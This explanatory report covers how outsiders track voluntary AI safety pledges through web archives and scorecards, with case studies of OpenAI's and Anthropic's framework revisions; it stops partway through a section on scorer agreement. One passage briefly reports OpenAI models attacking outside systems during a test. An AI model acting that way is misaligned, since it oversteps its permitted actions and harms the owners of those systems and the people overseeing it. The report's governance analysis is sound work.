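# Public Tracking of Voluntary AI Safety Commitments: Archives, Scorecards and Crowd Verification

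## What have AI companies promised, and what does checking a promise involve?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises, not required by law, that AI companies make about how they will test, secure and release their models. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Governments have since gathered two more sets, one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and one in Washington in September 2026, and most leading developers have also written their own safety policies. No government appointed anyone to monitor the first two sets, and the third has only a working group of officials. Outsiders such as researchers, journalists and nonprofits have done most of the checking. Some keep trackers, which are public records, updated over time, of what companies pledged and whether they kept each pledge.

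| Pledge | Who signed | Dates | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | None | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (United States); Cohere (Canada); Mistral AI (France); G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates); Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea); Zhipu AI (China). February 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
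| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) | None at signing; the companies later agreed to dates in December 2026 and January 2027 | A working group of the White House's AI task force |

### From the White House to Seoul

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts try to make new models misbehave (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and to reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, prioritize research on societal risks, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

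Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report alongside a new model, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to "prioritize" research.

The scope clause makes even the easy cases harder to check. Commitments that mention particular models cover only those "more powerful than the current most advanced model" of the signing company. If "current" means at the time of signing, nearly every flagship released in 2026 is in scope. If it means at the time of each release, a company can release any number of smaller models without reporting on them. The July 2023 version instead covered models more powerful than any then released, and its examples of released models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came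 into force, and they set no deadlines.

Each company that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to them. Under the commitments, each company sets thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explains how it chose them, and states in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

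Under the Seoul pledge, companies may change their approach later, but they agreed to announce such changes and give their reasons. A substantive silent edit (an unannounced change to a published pledge) would therefore break that agreement by itself.

The transparency paragraphs are less strict. Companies may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial details to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders take no part. The British technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

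Three signatories had frameworks before the Seoul summit opened. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. By December 2025, the list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had grown to twelve companies. These frameworks make a general pledge specific enough to test because they define the company's danger levels and its responses to them. However, each company writes its own framework and can change the standard it is tested against.

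### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign. The accord has four layers, which the Free Press Journal quoted at length in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team must make sure the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator must also assess whether they do. An independent committee of the board receives the reports.

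Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised them before. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism.

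The administration's AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, then adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is to run a working group on the accord with the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This working group is the closest thing to a monitor that any of the three sets has had, though the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

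The commitments had no deadlines until December, when the six companies met with the task force and then agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce their plans for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, so a company that tries to convene the committee and fails has arguably kept its promise. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

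### Where the law now reaches

Some voluntary commitments are now legal requirements. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it.

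The law lists topics that a framework has to address but lets the company decide how to address them. The state can then hold the company to its own words. Breaking a pledge was once only embarrassing but can now lead to a civil penalty, and watchdogs have already accused companies of breaches. One obvious drawback is that a company can lower its legal exposure by promising less, or by promising it vaguely. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. Only the state's attorney general can seek it. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Promises about watermarks or research on bias fall outside that definition.

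New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

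The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them. The public is entitled to at most summaries, and only where publication would help manage the risk, so the code gives outsiders little information for checking a company's promises.

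### The five steps of checking

Checking a pledge takes five steps: preserve the text, decide what it requires, find evidence, reach a verdict, and attach a consequence. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by the next summit is about as easy to check as any in AI safety, because it has a date and calls for a public document, but every step still involves some difficulty.

The first step in checking a promise is to establish what the text said and who had signed it at a given date. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds a copy of the Seoul commitments from September 2024 with sixteen names on it. The update log on the official web page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes an entry for 7 February 2025 recording that "additional organisations" had joined, but does not name them. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation,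 reported that day that they were Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Someone relying on the current list alone would conclude that 01.AI had almost nine months to write a framework, when it had joined only days before the Paris summit. A snapshot, meaning a dated copy kept by someone other than the publisher, prevents this error by showing who had signed by that date.

The record of the 2026 accord is more fragile. Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, and the White House posted the December deadlines on X. The people who run those accounts can delete the posts, and press reports are a poor substitute because they differ on the wording. Duball reports that the companies will ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in intended ways". The Free Press Journal has "unintended", which must be right. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force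 sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will announce "a process" for internal controls by 31 December, while Stan reports that they will announce a roadmap and a timeline. A company that published a process without dates would meet the Reuters version of the promise but not Stan's.

Sometimes outsiders have no text to preserve. For example, a separate voluntary framework, under which the US government reviews frontier models, is confidential. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, which asked the president to release the framework. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

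Once the wording of a promise is secure, someone has to decide what it requires. The Seoul signatories promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks". IBM summarized the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately from the twelve companies with frameworks and from the companies that have published nothing. That seems fair, but another reader could classify them differently. The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory with no such model might argue that it has nothing to cover in a framework, although the promise to publish has no exception for that case. The usual remedy is to divide the pledge into specific questions, called indicators, that often have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the company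 published a document, whether it did so before the summit opened, and whether the document contains thresholds and a procedure for a model that crosses one.

Evidence is easy to find for those questions, because anyone can check whether the document is on the company's website. It is much harder to get for the central promise of the Seoul text, to hold back a model whose risks no safeguard can contain, because the test results and the discussions about them are internal to the company. A similar problem arose with an earlier promise, made at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. The public learned this from a journalist because nobody was obliged to publish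 a record of access given and refused.

A verdict also needs rules, preferably set before anyone knows which companies they will count against. A framework published six months after the Paris summit could be marked "kept late" or "broken", and a tracker without the first category will treat a slow company like one that never published. In its December 2025 list, METR named six signatories that had not yet published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Ten months after the summit, those six had clearly missed the deadline. The list records whether a company published a framework, and METR noted that including a document did not mean endorsing its substance.

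Checking a promise also involves a consequence for breaking it, and the Seoul text sets none. A signatory that missed the deadline lost no licence, paid no fine and stayed on the list. The 2026 accord relies on outside auditors, who can improve the evidence a good deal but don't add a consequence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Bogen wanted measurement standards, a channel for reporting failed checks to the outsiders they concern, an obligation to fix what the testers find, and a clear division of responsibility.

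Outsiders have three main tools, and each covers a different part of this work. Archives preserve the text. A series of snapshots can also show roughly when a document appeared, changed or vanished, but not whether a company did what it wrote. Scorecards grade and compare companies at one date. Their makers turn pledges into indicators, look for evidence and give marks, as researchers have already done for the White House commitments. A scorecard depends on the judgment of the few people who make it, and it goes out of date quickly unless they repeat it.

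In crowd verification, many volunteers make that judgment separately, and a fixed rule combines their ratings. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write and rate short corrections to other people's posts. A crowd mainly helps to reach a verdict, though its members may also find evidence that a small team would miss. It needs a preserved text and a clear question, and it can see only what is public. None of the three tools can impose a penalty, which depends on a customer, an investor, a journalist or, since January 2026, the attorney general of California taking notice.

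## Can archives show when a pledge was changed or withdrawn?

Archives can show that a company changed a pledge, and roughly when, if someone saved the page before and after the change. This works well for the best-known safety frameworks, because the companies number their versions and many people read them closely. It works less well for ordinary web pages, where a company can delete a paragraph without telling anyone.

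### From a live page to evidence

To build this kind of archive, someone first has to decide which web pages contain a company's promises and list their addresses. A program then downloads those pages on a schedule, which determines how precisely readers can date a change. They can date it to within about twelve hours if the program runs twice a day, but only to within a month if it runs monthly. The archive also misses any wording that the company adds and removes between downloads.

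A downloaded web page includes menus, cookie notices and links to other articles, which change often and have nothing to do with the pledge. The people who run the archive therefore specify which part of each page holds the document, and the program discards the rest. A careful archive also keeps the raw download in case those instructions are wrong.

Trackers still record some trivial changes. In September 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker of company policies, logged a change to the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI had only removed a title header, added a loading indicator and rearranged some related links, though these edits changed three of the page's eight sentences.

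The archive then stores each cleaned version with its capture time and often a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A matching hash shows that the copy has not changed since the hash was computed, but not that the copy was accurate to begin with or that the stated date is right. Cryptographic timestamps can help with the date.

A program then compares the new version with the last one, line by line, and marks what the company added and removed. This works well for small edits. The Platform Governance Archive, at the University of Bremen, published a briefing titled "WeChat Drops the Word 'Permanent' from Deletion Promise", about a one-word change that few users would have spotted. Line-by-line comparison is much less useful after a complete rewrite, when nearly every line differs.

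Last, a person has to decide whether the change matters. In August 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that OpenAI had reorganized its safety page, which no longer featured the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported the company's test results for a new model and linked to the April 2025 version as its current framework. Someone who saw only the comparison might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had withdrawn the framework.

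Readers can also underrate a small edit. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its update log, and the company argued at the time that the relevant risks did not depend much on theft by employees. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month (Anthropic, 2026), so it narrowed the standard at about the time the standard took effect. Whether the change was minor depends on how likely insider theft is, which can't be determined by using a program to compare versions of the policy.

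### Who keeps the copies

The Wayback Machine has by far the widest coverage. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, opened it to the public in 2001, and it passed a trillion saved pages in October 2025. Its crawlers (programs that visit and copy pages) return at irregular intervals, but anyone can have a page saved immediately and compare two saved copies. Nobody at the Internet Archive checks these comparisons for broken promises, so the service mostly helps people who already suspect a change.

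Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, checks a much shorter list of documents on a fixed schedule. It has two collections on generative AI. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, started the older one in September 2023 to study whether AI services would comply with draft laws, and volunteers later took it over. According to Open Terms Archive, that collection checked 141 documents from 48 services twice a day until 1 December 2025. The newer collection, which covers the European Union, started on 11 November 2025 and checks 56 documents from 12 services, also twice a day. At least 36 services in the older collection are therefore missing from the newer one.

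The Platform Governance Archive works closely with Open Terms Archive and uses data from the newer collection, whose server is in Bremen. The Bremen researchers add valuable long-term curation and short briefings on what has changed. But they don't keep a second, independent copy of those documents, so both projects lose the same days if the captures fail.

Neither project is an obvious place to archive safety frameworks, which regulate the company itself. The newer collection exists to show how AI providers regulate the use of their products, which suggests a focus on terms of service and privacy policies.

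The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, fills that gap with Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and lists violations. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a consistent pattern of commitments giving way when they conflict with shipping a model. Watchtower is the most relevant of the four to AI safety pledges, but it also relies most on its maker's judgment. The violations it lists are accusations, whereas a change in wording is a matter of record once someone has saved both texts. Readers can, and probably should, check the wording changes against the Wayback Machine, which takes a few minutes.

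### Why copies go missing

*When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) sampled about a million web pages and found that 38% of those that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later, and 8% of those from 2023 were already gone. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton, 2021) checked links to specific pages in New York Times articles and found that a quarter were dead. Among a sample of those that still worked, 13% led to a page whose content had changed significantly since the Times linked to it. Changed pages are a worse problem for anyone tracking pledges, because they load normally, with no sign that the text used to be different. Both studies cover the web in general, and well-known policy documents may last longer. OpenAI, for example, still hosts its 2023 framework.

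Captures also fail for more mundane reasons. Many modern pages load their text with a script after the page opens, and a crawler that doesn't run the script saves the page without its text. A tracker can also miss a new policy if it watches only the old PDF. OpenAI published its 2023 and 2025 frameworks as separate files, so a program watching the first file would have reported no change. The tracker has to watch the page that links to the file as well as the file itself. Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help "restore failing terms" in both of its generative-AI collections, which suggests that this tracking takes a lot of upkeep.

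Site owners can also tell archive crawlers to stay away, block them outright, or ask the Internet Archive to remove copies it already holds. News publishers have done more of this since 2025 because they worry that AI companies will use archived articles as free training data. Nieman Lab's *News publishers limit Internet Archive access due to AI scraping concerns* (January 2026) counted 241 news sites that told at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers to stay away. USA Today Co. owned most of them, but The New York Times was also blocking the crawlers.

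Some recent gaps have causes other than blocking. In October 2025, Nieman Lab reported that the Wayback Machine held 87% fewer captures of 100 news homepages from mid-May to the start of October than from January to mid-May. The Internet Archive attributed the drop to a breakdown in some of its own archiving projects.

Neither count covers the AI companies' own sites, so the gaps have widened for news but may not have widened for the pledges themselves. The gaps in news still matter because the accord of September 2026 survives largely in social media posts and press reports. When publishers block archives, they also leave a less complete record of what AI companies promised.

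### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sorted models into four levels of risk, from low to critical, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI was to score each model before and after adding safeguards, and release depended on the second score. On 15 April 2025 the company replaced the framework with version 2, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists twelve key changes at the end.

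The old text is easy to find on OpenAI's own server and in AGORA's third-party entry, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Anyone can check the list of changes by comparing the old text with the new.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In OpenAI's list of changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a risky model | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | In part |
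| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Left to usage rules and monitoring | Yes |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | No requirement | Yes |
| Versions tested | Include "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Depend on access, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | No |
| Outside checks | Evaluations "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties" | Outsiders test if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" | No |
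| Critical level in cybersecurity (first of two tests) | Working exploits "across all software projects" | Working exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | No |

OpenAI gave reasons for the changes it listed. It had narrowed the framework to severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion did not fit this narrower scope. It preferred testing safeguards continuously to running occasional drills. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it added that models now improved so often that it needed automated tests to keep up.

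OpenAI's explanation for the first row is odd. It wrote that it was dropping the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, yet a model had to get back to "medium" before release. Both versions let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities once safeguards had reduced the risk, but the old text specified how far the risk had to fall. The new one leaves that decision to an internal advisory group and then to the company's leadership. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment".

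Most of the public argument was about changes OpenAI had announced. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the treatment of persuasion a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher at another organization thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is vague and hard to test before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He disliked the loss of persuasion and the lower risk levels but thanked OpenAI for publishing its approach.

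Critics also attacked a new clause under which OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause was a warning sign of a race to the bottom. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. An outsider could check the first condition fairly easily.

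Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed a change missing from the list. The new text no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose, here a harmful one. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he also said he was glad to see the framework updated. He was right about the testing. The new version does require tests on a model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, which covers some of the same ground, but its instructions for those tests mention fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when the company releases the weights. The testing entry in OpenAI's list refers to "more detail" and does not mention the removal.

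OpenAI published the full revised text, but its list of changes left out the change to testing and the weaker promise on audits, so a reader who relied on the list would have missed both.

The change in the last row of the table was also missing from the list, but this one made the framework stricter. A model that can break into many well-defended systems is easier to build than one that can break into all software, so the new wording makes it easier for a model to qualify as critical. A tracker that records only weakened promises would have missed this change. The difference in wording became important in September 2026, when OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the critical level in cybersecurity and described its abilities in terms very close to the 2025 wording.

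The events of 2026 also show why it matters which version of a pledge was in force on a given day. In July, after OpenAI models attacked outside systems during a test, safety experts argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that the models had crossed the critical threshold, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. The April 2025 version of the framework applied at the time. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and described most of it as dating back to 2023. That description is misleading for the disputed passages, because OpenAI had reworded both the cybersecurity threshold and the pause requirement in 2025.

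OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the critical level. When it announced that Astra had reached that level, it still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, but the dated pages show that it wasn't met.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's change was larger, and the company was more open about it. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, versions up to 2.2 kept that commitment.

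Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains both the old position and the new one because the company kept its earlier change notes at the back. In the October 2024 note, Anthropic reaffirms a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The new introduction separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second set is more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

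Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have such safety arguments, it will delay until it matches them. Neither situation covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most likely case. Some groups that grade AI companies regard this as a weakened pause pledge.

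Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Another reason given in its announcement was that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, and that a single company might be unable to provide some safeguards at the higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers. It said it could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

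In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", though the company will grade its own progress in public. The Midas Project's general complaint that AI companies both write the standards and grade themselves against them applies here.

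In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That is a fair reading, since Anthropic had described the policy as revisable in the document itself. It also means the old pause pledge was never as firm as it sounded, and Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the wrong impression.

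Anthropic made this revision openly, announcing the change, giving reasons and keeping the old versions online. But the record of what changed is incomplete. Anthropic promises in the policy to record the differences from the previous version in the changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a web page for the details. Anthropic's version list has marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not have helped much, but a table showing what became of each old promise would have. For now, outsiders have to make that table themselves.

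Archives also have to keep up with frequent revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. Some of the updates were clarifications, which also need to be read. Version 3.0 had set a threshold at the point where AI could compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. The company said that this did not significantly change the substance, but anyone who had thought doubled productivity would count would see a different threshold.

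### Changes that nobody announces

The clearest documented case of a silent edit involves Anthropic and the 2023 White House commitments. TechCrunch reported in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* (March 2025) that Anthropic had deleted several of the commitments from its transparency page, including pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias. The watchdog that runs Watchtower had noticed the deletion about a week after it happened. Anthropic then said it remained committed to the pledges and would add a section to make this clear.

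Saved copies showed that the text had been removed, but not whether Anthropic had withdrawn the promise or just tidied a page. The company clarified this only after a journalist wrote about it. A tracker should therefore record "removed from the website" and "withdrawn by the company" as separate events, and leave the second blank until the company answers.

An unannounced edit matters more in a safety framework, because the Seoul commitments and California's SB 53 both call on companies to explain important changes. If OpenAI made its unlisted changes to testing and audits today, it would have to explain them or argue that they weren't material.

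Web archives can't catch changes to policies that never appear on a web page, but these changes can sometimes be detected from how a model behaves. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records which requests they refuse. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and moderation tool, and on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and found evidence that it could detect policy changes the companies had not announced. The method suits rules that affect a model's answers, but it would not reveal that a company had stopped auditing its safety tests.

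## How do scorecards grade AI companies against their pledges?

A saved copy of a pledge shows what a company promised, but someone still has to judge whether the company kept its promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments and published a reason for every score.

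The scores show which companies document their safety work and which document very little. They are much less useful for checking whether a company kept a particular promise, and differences of a few points mean almost nothing.

### From eight commitments to 480 judgments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and took the wording from the commitments. For example, in the commitment on societal risks, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research and privacy, and protect children. The researchers turned that sentence into four indicators. Scoring 16 companies on all 30 indicators required 480 judgments.

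They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies. They searched by hand, then ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done under each indicator, and checked the pages it linked to. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they wanted companies to control their own scores through what they published. A company therefore can't lose points over a hostile article, but it can raise its score by writing more about itself.

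Another way to collect evidence is to ask the companies directly. Reporting for MIT Technology Review in 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agreed with hers but were far more detailed and also covered the nine later signatories.

Two researchers judged every case separately, giving a source and a quotation for each mark. All four then discussed the cases where the two disagreed. The wording of the commitments left them a lot to interpret. For example, they took "empower" to mean that a company names a trust and safety team and gives it adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection AI got that point.

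The researchers were strict with OpenAI, which got no point for helping citizens understand AI even though it and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education. The pledge mentions the technology's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact", and the researchers thought the fund covered only capabilities. They were more lenient with Meta, which got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation. The researchers had decided to credit helpful steps even when a company also did things that undermined them. Both decisions are defensible, but another pair of scorers could easily have reversed them.

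The researchers also refined their criteria when disagreements showed that a question was unclear. That is probably unavoidable with a text this vague, but it means they settled some of the rules after seeing the evidence.

### Who scored well

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53% (Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the published version). Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps promote them, but none got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

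The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the cut-off, so the two-month head start explains little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices were closer to the commitments to begin with.

Inflection AI is an exception to this pattern, because it signed in July 2023 but scored 37%, which is typical of the later group. The other six early signatories were also the six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. These six averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The signing date therefore seems to matter less than whether a company is a big model developer.

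Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A company could meet two of the indicators, both about sharing information, by belonging to the Forum. All six members got both points, while the ten other companies together got four of a possible twenty. That difference accounts for about five points of the 34-point gap between the groups. Some of the later signatories also barely develop models, and the White House had asked them to make essentially the same promises as OpenAI.

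### What a zero means

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none got full marks. A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator describes, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights.

The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how they do it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything about their own conduct. A company may also have good reasons to keep its security measures quiet, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues explain this in their method section, but the phrase "systemically poor performance" in their abstract is misleading, and "no public evidence" would have been more accurate.

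The graders have a reasonable answer to the concern that disclosure could help someone steal a model. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators on model weights, and between them they met all three, so other companies could probably disclose as much without making theft easier.

The paper also contains a second average for weight security, 22.9%, because it scores Palantir in two different ways. In the detailed tables, the researchers gave Palantir all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. In the text, they counted it among the eleven companies with zero. Those three points raise the average from 17% to 23% and Palantir's own total from 37% to 47%.

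The companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92%, and default points played an even larger part there. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full marks, but only eight made models that produce audio or images. The researchers gave the other eight all four points because a company without such models cannot have broken a pledge to mark their output. Apple did have audio and image models and scored zero. Default points are reasonable for a single pledge but cause trouble in the total, where a company could gain 13 percentage points (four points out of 30) for having nothing to mark.

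A scorecard could instead leave out questions that do not apply to a company. Anthropic's flagship models produce neither audio nor images, and its score would fall only from 80% to 77%, while Nvidia's would fall from 50% to 42%. If the questions about weights were also removed for Palantir, its score would fall from 47% to 30%, because half of its fourteen points were awarded by default.

The scores also depend on weighting. Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, with two. In the paper's table that weights all eight commitments equally, the average score is 49% and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

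### How often the two scorers agreed

Before any discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so researchers usually correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

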